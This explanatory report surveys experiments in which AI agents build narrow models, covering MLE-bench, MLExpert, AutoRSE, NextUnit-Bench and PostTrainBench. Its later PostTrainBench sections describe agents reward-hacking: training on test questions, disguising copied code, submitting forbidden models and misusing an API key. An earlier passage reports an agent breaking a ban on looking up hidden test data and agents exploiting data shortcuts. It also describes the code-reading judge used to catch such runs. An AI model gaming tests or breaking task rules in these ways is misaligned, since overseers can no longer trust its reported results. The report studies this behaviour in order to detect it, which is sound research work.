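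The records of these runs also help show whether agents do more than tune settings. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs, Malena settled on a design within its first 17 recorded versions. One model turned each photograph into a list of numbers, a second step found the most similar known whales, and a small classifier decided whether the whale was new. The remaining 63 versions changed parts of this design, such as the image model or the threshold for declaring a new whale. Brilliantov and colleagues compare this to tuning, except that the agent varies pieces of code as well as numbers.

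The study's results support having one general agent build narrow models, rather than an elaborate division of labor among several. But the harnesses with several agents used the same language model throughout, so the study doesn't test Drexler's idea of a builder that coordinates many different specialised tools.

### Training a model to build models

Another approach is to train the language model itself for this work. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. On MLE-bench Lite, with 12 hours and one H200 graphics processor per competition, its medal rate was 37.9%. Training raised this to 72.7%, in three stages:

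| After this stage | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning on general coding and tool use | 47.0% |
| Fine-tuning on machine-learning and scientific experiments | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.7% |

To create training tasks, a team of agents converted other Kaggle competitions into the same format, and people checked the results and kept 154. Du and colleagues added tasks from an existing collection and from scientific papers, leaving out any that overlapped with the benchmark. In the second round of fine-tuning, the model learned from 636 runs by two larger models. When a run reached a good result and then got much worse, the researchers removed everything after the peak so that the model would not imitate it.

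Reinforcement learning is difficult here because a run can last for hours and include many experiments. Du and colleagues therefore gave a reward after each experiment and applied it to every decision the model had made since the previous one. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the model's actions caused an error,} \\ -0.6 & \text{if there was no such error but nothing to score,} \\ -0.4 + T & \text{if the result would win no medal,} \\ 1 + T & \text{for bronze or silver,} \\ 2 + T & \text{for gold.} \end{cases}$$

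The term $T$ is 0.2 if the result is better than the last valid one, −0.2 if it is worse, and 0 if it is the same or the first. A model that crashes, then gets a valid result without a medal, then a better one, then a bronze would receive rewards of −1, −0.4, −0.2 and 1.2. Two methods that score only complete runs reached 56.1% and 60.6%, which was worse than using no reinforcement learning. Removing $T$ from the reward gave 66.7%.

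MLExpert matched the much larger GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which both scored 72.7%, and came close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 77.3%. The test has only 22 competitions, so each is worth 4.5 points and the order of these models means little. The improvement over the original model is much more convincing. It largely persisted when Du and colleagues replaced their own harness with Claude Code, with which the model scored 42.4% before training and 69.7% after.

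A company could use a small specialist like this to reduce the cost of building narrow models, although the graphics processor would probably still be most of the cost. The training also carried over to some other work. MLExpert was better than the original model at designing a workflow that helps a weaker model solve mathematics problems, and at improving components of research algorithms.

### Improving recommender systems

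*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve a working model, as many companies want to do. It gave agents six published recommender algorithms. Three predict the next item a user will want, and three predict whether a user will click or respond to an item. Each agent had the working code, 12 hours and one H200 graphics processor, with no internet access and no feedback from the test data. The paper tested seven combinations of three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) and three harnesses, running each combination three times per task.

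On average, the agents beat the original algorithm in 35 of the 42 combinations of agent and task, and the mean improvement was 16.1%. The agents gained an average of 63% on one algorithm, TIGER, and without it the mean gain is about 6.8%. Tian and colleagues note that the settings of newer algorithms such as TIGER are far from fully tuned. On the three click-prediction tasks, where there was less room to improve, the gain was 3.1%. On IntSR, which handles search and recommendation together, five of the seven agents made the algorithm worse.

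A language model sorted the agents' 4,425 experiments by type. It classed 59.0% as combining several models, 26.2% as tuning numerical settings and 6.6% as changing the training procedure. It classed only 8.3% as changing the features, model structure or loss function. Tian and colleagues conclude that current agents are engineering optimisers that rarely improve the algorithm itself. But these figures count experiments, and an agent can test a new way of averaging existing predictions far more quickly than a new design. In one run, a better learning-rate schedule improved the validation score by 3.4%, while adding information about the items' content improved it by 6.6%.

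Tian and colleagues then tested whether the agents lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. Asking an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash to brainstorm eight ideas and pick the best made little difference on most tasks. Giving it a library of ideas from research papers and winning competition entries raised its scores by 14.2% on average, so it could evidently implement good ideas that it had not come up with itself. Almost half of this gain again came from TIGER. They did not repeat the experiment with the two stronger models.

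### What a medal leaves out

Kaggle competitions are public, so a language model may have been trained on winning solutions. Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena's programs with 1,350 public solutions and looked for pairs that shared unusually much code by the standard of human solutions. They found none among 924,750 pairs. This makes copying unlikely, but a model could still reuse a winning approach from its training data in newly written code.

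Malena also attempted 40 tasks from NatureBench, in which agents try to beat the results of recent scientific papers. It succeeded on 21.7% of tasks with GLM 5.2 and 26.7% with Kimi K3. NatureBench has no public collection of solutions, which reduces the risk that agents have memorised them. However, the agents could check their test scores as often as they liked, and only the best score counted, which makes it easier to fit the test data.

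Some competitions in MLE-bench also contain mistakes. In one, the folder of test images included the outlines that the agent was supposed to draw. Brilliantov and colleagues fixed this and two similar leaks, along with a competition that lacked data the agent needed. The benchmark's maintainers knew about all four mistakes but left them in place to keep old and new scores comparable. The three leaks could add at most four points to a score on all 75 competitions, though the 45 competitions outside the study may have other leaks.

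A competition also begins after someone has done much of an engineer's work by deciding what to predict, collecting and labelling the data, and choosing a single number to measure success. The company with the motors and pumps would first have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more failing bearing. OpenAI chose competitions whose training and test data come from the same distribution, but the company needs a detector that works on machines it has not yet installed.

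Nobody has to run the winning model afterwards, either. The agent submits only predictions, so it isn't penalized for averaging ten large models, even if that makes each future prediction about ten times as expensive. A medal therefore doesn't reflect the running cost $n$ or the yearly upkeep $M$ in the break-even calculation. The next section covers Chen and colleagues' test, NextUnit-Bench, which asks for a working program instead of a table of predictions.

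## An experiment on building predictors for unseen machines

A fault detector that works on the motors in its training data can fail on a new motor. Researchers have mostly tried to make the detector more general. The alternative is to build a new detector for each kind of machine, which used to require an engineer every time. Chen and colleagues asked whether a general agent can now do this work. If it can, they argue, generality is moving "from the model to the modeler," meaning that the builder has to be general but the models it builds can be narrow.

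### One model for every bearing

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, training a single model on ten public bearing datasets. It uses a 3-billion-parameter Llama language model to combine the vibration signal, images of the signal's frequency content, and text about the bearing, its speed and its load. When they mixed all the data and split it at random, the model identified the correct condition 99.40% of the time. But a random split puts samples from the same machines in both the training and the test data.

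They then trained on nine datasets and tested on the tenth, repeating this for each dataset. Accuracy was below 50% on nine of the ten. On the XJTU bearings it was 20.26%, about what guessing would give. The model was better at telling healthy bearings from faulty ones, with accuracies between 63% and 91%.

Even the general model needed fitting to each new machine, but a few labelled samples from that machine usually restored most of the lost accuracy. With five samples per fault class under each of up to three operating conditions, accuracy on XJTU rose to 95.63%, though it improved much less on two datasets with many operating conditions. The remaining test samples could come from the same bearings as the labelled ones, which makes this test easier than diagnosing an unseen bearing.

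### How NextUnit-Bench works

Chen and colleagues' test, NextUnit-Bench, contains 24 public datasets. Eight are for identifying a machine's condition, such as which fault it has. Seven are for predicting how long a machine will last, six for estimating how worn it is, and three for warning of abnormal behavior or coming failure. The machines include bearings, gearboxes, batteries, jet engines, wind turbines, oil wells and trucks.

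For the three datasets that have no independent machines, the benchmark holds out whole operating conditions, such as a speed or load. It splits many datasets in more than one way, which gives 58 splits in all.

The agent has two hours for each split, including the time it spends reasoning. It is told what to predict and how its errors will be scored, but not the name of the dataset. It may use the internet as an engineer would, but not to look for the hidden data or existing answers. It can also ask the evaluator whether its program runs. The evaluator reports errors such as an empty output but reveals nothing about the hidden machines. In some tasks the finished predictor receives its data in order and can use only the readings that have arrived so far, as it would on a working machine.

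The 24 datasets measure error in different units, so the benchmark compares each result with a fixed baseline:

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{E}{B}\right).$$

Here $E$ is the loss, or error, of the agent's predictor and $B$ is the baseline's loss. If the baseline's loss is 0.40 and the agent's is 0.24, the ratio is 0.6 and $S = 40$, so the agent has removed 40% of the baseline's error. If the agent's loss is 0.60, $S$ is zero, the same score an agent gets for delivering nothing.

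The baseline is the average loss of two simple models, a random forest and a small neural network, neither tuned to the task. This somewhat inflates the scores. If the forest's loss is 0.30 and the network's is 0.50, the baseline is 0.40, and an agent that delivered only the forest would score 25. When Chen and colleagues instead used the better of the two models on each split as the baseline, the best agent's score on 23 datasets fell from 43.6 to 37.0, but the order of the leading agents stayed the same.

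### The agents' scores

The runs took place in September and October 2026. The table gives the average over the 24 datasets, followed by the share of runs that ended without a working predictor and the share that ended with one worse than the baseline.

| Builder or method | $S$ | No working predictor | Worse than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
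| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 | 0.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| AutoGluon or FLAML, with added features | 18.7 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 (local) | 16.5 | 3.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6 (local) | 14.3 | 29.3% | 27.6% |
| FLAML | 13.5 | – | – |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | 12.5 | – | – |
| AutoGluon | 11.6 | – | – |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 11.2 | – | – |

Predicting the same value every time scores 3.9. Complete re-runs changed no frontier agent's average by more than 1.2 points, so the averages are stable for this set of datasets. A different set could easily give different averages, since the 95% interval for Astra runs from 32.4 to 53.8. Results on single datasets are much noisier, and two runs of the same agent on one dataset can differ by more than 30 points. A company with one type of pump gets one of these noisy results rather than the average.

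Astra's predictor did worse than the baseline, an untuned standard model, in 5 of 58 runs (8.6%). The score counts each of these predictors as zero, however bad it was. When Chen and colleagues let scores fall as low as −100, which means twice the baseline's loss, Astra's average dropped to 33.8 and Kimi K3 took first place with 37.7. Kimi K3 may therefore have been the better builder for an operator who fears one terrible detector more than several mediocre ones.

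The agents in this test worked alone, whereas a person supervised the agents in *Agentic AI for PHM Pipeline Development*, an entry to a 2026 prediction challenge. That entry received an official score of 0.9983, and according to its report, human supervision was essential for choosing directions and managing risks.

### AutoML and general models for time series

AutoGluon and FLAML received the same prepared inputs as the baseline and a target of two hours. Nearly every AutoGluon run exceeded the target, without penalty. Adding a bank of generic signal features raised both tools' scores to 18.7. On the CWRU bearings, those features raised the AutoML score from 0 to above 90. On four harder datasets, including the Paderborn bearings and a hydraulic rig, the AutoML score stayed below 15, while Astra scored between 21 and 100.

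These inputs sampled only part of the longer recordings and limited the number of training rows. An engineer who prepared better inputs would probably have gotten better results from AutoML, so the comparison is with AutoML used without an engineer. AutoML also scored zero on one dataset of machine sounds because nobody ran it on that dataset. Leaving that dataset out raises AutoML's best score only to 19.5.

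The comparison with foundation models is less conclusive. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned MOMENT and Chronos-2 on every split with a single fixed procedure. Both did well on some bearings but scored below 2 on ten or more datasets. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026) describes Chronos-2 as a 120-million-parameter forecasting model, but most of these tasks require predicting a fault class or a remaining life rather than the next readings. Tuning the procedure to each dataset might also have helped, though the agents were meant to do that kind of work.

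The published training data for these two models contain none of the 24 datasets, so the test was fair in that respect. This isn't true of all foundation models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) mentions that a well-known forecasting benchmark had to redefine "zero-shot" after widespread leakage of test data into foundation models.

### Published methods, implemented by their rival

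Chen and colleagues also compared Astra with the research literature. They chose 20 papers on four of the datasets, mostly by citation count, and had Astra implement each method from its paper within two hours. They tested each of the five Paderborn papers on three splits, which brought the total to 30 implementations.

| Dataset | Average of published methods | Best published method | Astra's own design | Implementations that beat Astra's design |
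|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MAPSS (jet engines) | 16.9 | 23.4 | 44.7 | 0 of 5 |
| N-CMAPSS (jet engines) | 31.8 | 48.3 | 38.1 | 2 of 5 |
| Paderborn (bearings) | 26.9 | 43.1 | 60.4 | 1 of 15 |
| Tennessee Eastman (chemical plant) | 30.4 | 47.5 | 30.1 | 3 of 5 |

Only 6 of the 30 implementations of published methods beat Astra's own design. But half of the 30 were for Paderborn, and on the other datasets 5 of the 15 implementations beat it. An engineer who knew in advance which paper to follow would have beaten Astra on two of the four datasets.

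Astra implemented the methods it was compared against, so any mistake it made in copying them improved its relative standing. Claude Opus 5.5 judged all 30 implementations faithful, but it was the only judge. As a better check, Astra tried to reproduce the papers' own results under the papers' rules, with four hours instead of two. It succeeded in 8 of 14 attempts, including six of eight on C-MAPSS but none of three on Paderborn. The evidence that Astra copied the methods properly is therefore weakest on Paderborn, which supplies half of the comparison.

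The C-MAPSS results also show how much a published error can depend on a scoring rule. Papers on this dataset usually cap an engine's remaining life at 125 flights, or cycles. If an engine has 200 cycles left and a model predicts 125, the capped error is zero, even though the prediction is 75 cycles too low. With the cap, three of the four methods tested both ways had errors of 13.7 to 18.7 cycles, close to their published errors. All four were off by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines when rebuilt to predict the true remaining life.

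Three methods with reported accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9% on the Paderborn dataset reached only 58% to 67% when a whole bearing of each class was held out, which is the split the papers seem to describe. Chen and colleagues could not obtain the original splits, so the gap may come from a different split, Astra's implementation or the methods themselves.

### Swapping the plans

Astra might have scored higher than Luna because it writes better code, has more knowledge of machines or makes better use of the data. To find out which, Chen and colleagues had the two agents exchange designs.

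After each run, a separate session of Astra read the delivered code and the commands that produced it, without seeing the data, and described the method in a plan of at most 900 Chinese characters, or about 500 English words. The plan included every choice the first agent had made, including settings it had selected by trial on the data, but no code or fitted coefficients. A second agent then received the plan with the usual task. It had to write all the code itself and could depart from the plan only where the plan conflicted with the task. It did not know who had designed the method.

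The plan for the milling-cutter predictor gives an idea of the detail. Each of its five regressions has two inputs. For one of them, after $k$ cuts, the inputs are

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i^{3}\right)^{1/4} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - e^{-k/10}.$$

Here $a_i$ measures how much the vibration differs between two axes during cut $i$. The first input accumulates over the life of the cutter. The second rises quickly during the first cuts and then levels off, to account for the running-in of a new tool. Two other instructions in the plan are to hold out whole cutters for validation and never to let the predicted wear decrease. With this plan, Luna matched Astra's score exactly.

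Across all the datasets, Luna's score rose from 31.0 to 36.8 when it used Astra's plans, which closed 44% of the gap between their original scores. On average, Luna gained 12.2 points on the 18 datasets where Astra had done better and lost 13.3 on the six where Astra had done worse. Astra's score fell from 44.2 to 31.5 when it used Luna's plans. With those plans, Astra made the same predictions as Luna on 16 of the 44 splits where the comparison was meaningful, although their programs shared only 1% to 3% of their lines.

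When Astra implemented Luna's plans, it scored half a point more than Luna. If Astra's advantage had been in programming, it should have kept some of that advantage here. But Astra had to follow the plans, so the result shows only that good coding adds little to a fixed design. Astra might well have improved Luna's designs if it had been free to change them.

Chen and colleagues then tested the agents' prior knowledge. Each agent wrote plans from the task description, the machine's documentation and a list of the files, fields and sampling rates, without seeing any readings. Each agent carried out its own plans and the other agent's on the data.

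| Plan written by | Had the writer worked with the data? | Carried out by Luna | Carried out by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Yes | 36.8 | 44.2 (its own run) |
| Luna | Yes | 31.0 (its own run) | 31.5 |
| Astra | No | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Luna | No | 26.0 | 28.0 |

When Astra and Luna planned without seeing the data, Astra's plans scored only about 1.5 points higher than Luna's, though the difference was 3.8 points in a second run with Luna. When they planned with the data, Astra's plans scored 5.8 points higher if Luna carried them out and 12.7 points higher if Astra did. Having to design before seeing the data lowered Astra's score by 14.7 points and Luna's by 5.0. Most of Astra's advantage therefore seems to come from trying things on a particular machine's data and learning from the results.

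In another test, Astra simplified its own plans by removing neural networks, merging groups of models into one and using only standard packages. It scored 42.6 when it followed these simplified plans, close to its usual 44.2, so following a plan does not by itself explain the loss. The result also makes it unlikely that the advantage came from large or elaborate models. Only 6 of Astra's 58 original designs used a neural network.

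Extra tools made no reliable difference either. Seven toolkits, including NASA's software for predicting failures, a maintenance guide from Amazon Web Services and a library of signal features called tsfresh, lowered the agents' scores by an average of 0.7 points over 15 trials. The only clear effect was a loss of 4.8 points when Astra used tsfresh. In Kim's experiments, however, a list of expected fault frequencies helped language models resist wrong advice about bearings. The results may differ because a model-building agent can calculate such frequencies itself.

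The two agents in the swap are a larger and a smaller model from the same company. Because they had similar training, they may have similar knowledge before they receive any data. Agents from different companies might differ more at that point.

### Why small local models could not use the plans

Some plants do not allow their data to leave the site, so they would need an agent that runs on their own hardware. Such agents performed poorly. Qwen3.6, which ran on a single workstation, failed to deliver a working predictor on 17 of 58 splits, almost always because it ran out of time. Gemma 4 nearly always delivered one, but its predictors were weak.

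Astra's plans made Qwen3.6 perform worse. The share of runs that ended with a working predictor fell from 57% to 32%, and the average score fell from 12.6 to 9.3. With Luna's plans, which were usually simpler, the share was almost unchanged at 53% and the average score was 14.7. Simplifying Astra's plans did not help, since only 31% of runs with the simplified versions ended with a working predictor.

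Chen and colleagues read 100 of the failed runs in full. In half of them, the agent progressed too slowly, often because one training command took most of the two hours or because the agent tuned the method before it had a working version. In another third, the agent was stuck in a loop, usually because it had not worked out how the evaluator would call its program. Of the runs that timed out, 45% had never submitted anything for checking.

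On splits where Qwen3.6 delivered a predictor both with and without Astra's plans, the scores differed by only about one point. Chen and colleagues conclude that ability affects the chance of completing a design and not the quality of the result. They write the expected score as

$$\bar{S} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - c}{\sigma}\right) Q,$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the agent carrying out the design, $c$ is the demand the design makes, $\sigma$ is the spread of the two, and $Q$ is the score of the completed design. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. For a design worth 44, an agent whose ability is one $\sigma$ above the demand completes it 84% of the time and can expect a score of 37. An agent one $\sigma$ below completes it 16% of the time and can expect 7.

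They did not estimate $\theta$ or $c$, so the formula describes the pattern without testing it. Also, the evidence for constant quality comes from the splits that Qwen3.6 could finish under both conditions, which are probably the easier ones.

The failure may not last. Doubling the time limit cut failed runs from 23 to 12 but did not raise the average score. A step-by-step guide added 6.4 points in one run and nothing in the next, and two identical runs differed by 7.5 points, so small improvements are hard to detect. A better harness may help. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, two small hosted models had error rates 3 to 4 percentage points higher in general coding harnesses than in one built for the task. In the purpose-built harness, one of them performed within the range of frontier agents, at about four cents a run. Training may also help. Du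 and colleagues' MLExpert is a trained version of the same Qwen model, but nobody has tried it on NextUnit-Bench.

### Familiar datasets and shortcuts

All 24 datasets are public. Astra identified 22 of them from the documentation alone, and Luna identified 18. As with the Kaggle competitions, the agents may have seen published solutions during training.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity with the datasets did not decide the ranking. Astra's lead over AutoML with added features was 24 points on five less familiar datasets and 23 on the well-known ones. Two of the agents show their reasoning, and the runs in which they named the dataset did not score detectably higher than the others. But familiarity clearly helps an agent that has to design without the data. Plans written without the data fell 8 to 12 points short of Astra's usual designs on the 16 best-known datasets, and 27 to 30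 points short on the other eight. Chen and colleagues accept that they cannot entirely rule out memorisation.

The ban on looking up answers also depended on the agents' cooperation, because no technical barrier enforced it. A scan of their commands found one violation. Kimi K3 looked up how long a hidden bearing test had lasted and wrote a wrong value into its program, which lowered its score.

Shortcuts in the data are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use these predictors. The people who collected one dataset on air-handling units had introduced faults in every unit on the same schedule. A predictor could therefore find the faults from the date and time, and most of the frontier agents built predictors that did. Testing on unseen units did not expose this, because those units followed the same schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount,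 scores as high as 86 fell to about 18 or lower.

In two other datasets, on oil wells and wind turbines, the length or position of the recordings revealed part of the answer, and Astra used both clues. Excluding the three datasets lowers Astra's average from 43.0 to 40.4 and Luna's from 30.8 to 29.2, but does not change the ranking of the agents.

The agents raised their scores without learning to recognise a fault, which comes close to reward hacking. Chen and colleagues do not regard it as cheating, since the task allowed timestamps and building engineers routinely include the time of day in their models. They often have good reason to, because a building's daily schedule affects the load on its equipment. But the data alone cannot show whether a pattern comes from the machine or from the way someone collected the readings. If a company had tested all its faulty pumps on Fridays, it could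 receive a predictor that scored well just by detecting the day of the week.

### Has generality moved to the modeller?

The results support part of the claim. In this experiment, a general agent that builds a separate predictor for each task did much better than AutoML or two fine-tuned foundation models. But the agent runs on a very large general model, so the approach still needs one. The general model now designs the predictors, which are much smaller.

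In *TabFM-Auto*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse for tables of data. Their general model, TabFM, reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without further training. They compared it on 51 datasets with a coding agent that was free to train any models except TabFM. On Elo ratings, which are calculated from how often one method beats another, TabFM scored 1785 and the agent 1469. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means TabFM would beat the agent about 86% of the time. One AutoML system, rated 1490, also came slightly ahead of the agent.

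The best results came from using both. The same agent reached 1980 when it left TabFM's weights unchanged and wrote code to prepare the data and adjust the predictions. For example, in a table on aircraft-wing noise, it recognised the physical quantities from the column names and added standard ratios from aeroacoustics, which reduced the error from 1.073 to 0.888.

Several of these researchers also developed TabFM. The agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a stronger agent might have done better alone. The kind of data probably matters too, because an agent has to decide what to measure in a vibration recording, whereas a table's columns are already defined. Machine data also come from few physical units, with different sensors and sampling rates. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason why their field still lacks a strong foundation model. The claim that generality moves to the modeller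 therefore looks most convincing in fields without a good general predictor. If someone develops one for machines, the best agents may build around it. The agents in NextUnit-Bench had a library of time-series foundation models installed and never used it, though they did use pretrained models for sound and images.

The experiment also relies on labelled data from other machines of the same kind. A plant that installs a new type of pump may have no recorded failures, leaving the agent nothing to learn from. Much of the research on general models aims to address this situation, but Zou and colleagues' results suggest that general models do not solve it yet either, beyond sometimes telling healthy machines from faulty ones.

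The agent still delivers a narrow model that runs without it. A typical Astra run took 32 minutes of active work and about 2.8 million tokens. This fits the infrastructure reading, but the agent never had to return to a predictor after the sensors, loads or machines had changed.

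## Experiments on agents that train small language models

An agent can also make a narrow model by training a small general language model for one job. This is the fine-tuning step in the procedure for moving an agent's calls to small models, except that an agent does it instead of an engineer. The resulting model can handle tasks that a regression on vibration data can't, such as turning a technician's request into a correctly formatted command.

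Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The result, a base model, is good at continuing text but awkward to use, because it may respond to an exam question by writing another question instead of an answer. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant. Engineers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often follow this with reinforcement learning. The result is called an instruction-tuned model.

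Many developers publish both a base model and their own post-trained version of it. Researchers can therefore have an agent post-train the base model and compare the result with the developer's version. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison.

### Ten hours with a base model

PostTrainBench has 28 jobs, each pairing one of four base models with one of seven target benchmarks. The base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, where the number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The agent gets one H100 graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. It gets no starter code, training data or settings, and nobody answers its questions. At the end it submits a checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained model's weights.

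The agent may use any training method and almost any data, but it has to follow these rules:

- It may not train on the target's test questions or answers.
- It may not change the scoring script or the templates that format the questions.
- It may train only the base model it received, and may not submit the developer's instruction-tuned version.
- The submitted model must run in the software environment the agent started with.

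The agent can run the scoring script on the target benchmark as often as it likes, which inflates the result somewhat.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 test problems. The agent found a public collection of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Training hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, and fixed a loading failure caused by a missing configuration file. The resulting model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained the model on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%.

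### The first scores

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the first results. The table compares the models it trained with the untrained base models, the same base models with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the developers' instruction-tuned versions. Each figure is a percentage averaged over the four base models.

| Target | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' version |
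|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
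| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The weight of each target is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{developer}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where the two scores are those of the developers' version and the base model. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one target adds the same amount to the average, about 6.2 points. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the total gap.

Much of this improvement came from teaching the models how to present an answer. GPQA is multiple-choice, so guessing would score 25%. The base models scored 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the required format, and after training by Opus 4.6 they scored about the same as guessing. Putting a few examples in the prompt fixes much of the same problem without training. The models trained by Opus 4.6 scored 5.1 points higher on the weighted average than untrained models given examples, but only because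 of function calling. On the other six targets together, the trained models scored slightly lower.

The harness affected some agents' scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness, while Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both OpenCode and Claude Code. Many agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit.

All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always after supervised fine-tuning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its jobs. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings. Similarly, agents in Tian and colleagues' recommender experiments mostly improved the engineering around an algorithm.

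### Where agents beat the developers

Rank and colleagues report three cases in which an agent's model outscored the developer's:

| Base model and target | Agent's model | Developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B on function calling | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B on function calling | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B on graduate-level science | 33% | 31% |

The science result is weak evidence. The test has 448 questions, so chance alone can easily produce a two-point difference, and the result was the best of many attempts by many agents.

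The function-calling results are more impressive, especially since official post-training can take thousands of hours of processor time. But the comparison favours the agent, because it could spend all its time on one skill, while Google needed Gemma to chat, reason, write code and handle many languages. Hugging Face did train SmolLM3 to use tools, but also to do many other things.

Function calling also suits this approach. The small model has to name the right function and copy the right values into a fixed format, and a program can check the result immediately. The agent can see which calls failed, change the training data and try again within hours.

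A clear score isn't enough for an agent to train a good model. A program can check answers to AIME problems as easily as it can check function calls, but the models Opus 4.6 trained reached only 5.0% on AIME, compared with 29.2% for the developers' versions. This is probably because a small base model already has most of the ability it needs to fill in a function call, whereas competition problems take reasoning that it can't learn from a few hours of imitation. In creative writing, the base model lacks that head start and the stories are judged by another language model, without a clear score. The agents' models remained far behind the developers' there too.

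### Cheating, and how the researchers found it

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that trained Gemma to 89%, repeatedly broke the rules on the same function-calling benchmark. The benchmark is available online with a portion labelled "train" that contains the test questions. In 12 runs, the agent reward-hacked with three of the four base models, mostly because it didn't notice what the "train" portion contained. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed inspection, but it still deserves caution.

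To find such cases, Rank and colleagues had another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex, judge the code from each run. They told it that the code was a student's work and asked whether the student had trained on test data or used a forbidden model. If the judge found a violation, the run received the base model's score.

An audit of a later batch of agents raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model ten times on all 448 science test questions and wrote in a code comment that this was to "overfit to GPQA". Other agents pasted test questions into their scripts as "synthetic" examples. Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions its model had failed and generated training data aimed at those failures. In another run, it used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the programming test, which is harder to detect and could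 be an honest mistake.

Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in its 84 runs. Eight were for HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs, so the penalty probably lowered its score there considerably. In one case it added "_custom" to the names of copied functions and changed nothing else, which looks like an attempt to hide the copying.

Agents broke other rules as well. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's instruction-tuned Qwen model and admitted this in a comment. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a key to OpenAI's models that it was allowed to use only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. At seven hours, after several models had produced garbled text, it used the key to generate training data anyway. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could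 see.

Rank and colleagues' results don't show a clear link between how capable an agent is and how often it breaks the rules. They suggest that more capable agents break the rules more, because the top scorer was also the most frequent offender. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no flags, and two of the other offenders, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, were among the weaker agents. A capable agent's violations may also be harder to find, and a judge that reads code can miss them.

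A contaminated model can look excellent to a company until customers use it. A language-model judge may not catch the problem if it tends to miss the same things as the builder.

### Version 1.1 and later scores

The benchmark's maintainers released version 1.1 in July 2026 to harden it against reward hacking. In this version, a submitted model that training made worse receives the base model's score. In the first results, a few agents had finished below the untrained models. In September they published rules for a judge of API use in version 1.2. The original judge had no instructions on API use, so it was not checking for violations like the one with OpenAI's key.

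In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) list official scores from version 1.1 and add results from their own runs. Their runs used a less powerful graphics processor and a harness with written guidance on planning, data preparation and training. The researchers also made the search for data easier by downloading suitable datasets in advance.

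| Agent | Official, version 1.1 | Run by Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | – | 36.4 |

The base models still score 7.5 and the developers' versions 51.1. Opus 4.8 has therefore closed 60% of the gap and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 66%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6 in the first results. The improvement is large, but the rules and conditions differ, so these numbers give only a rough idea of its pace.

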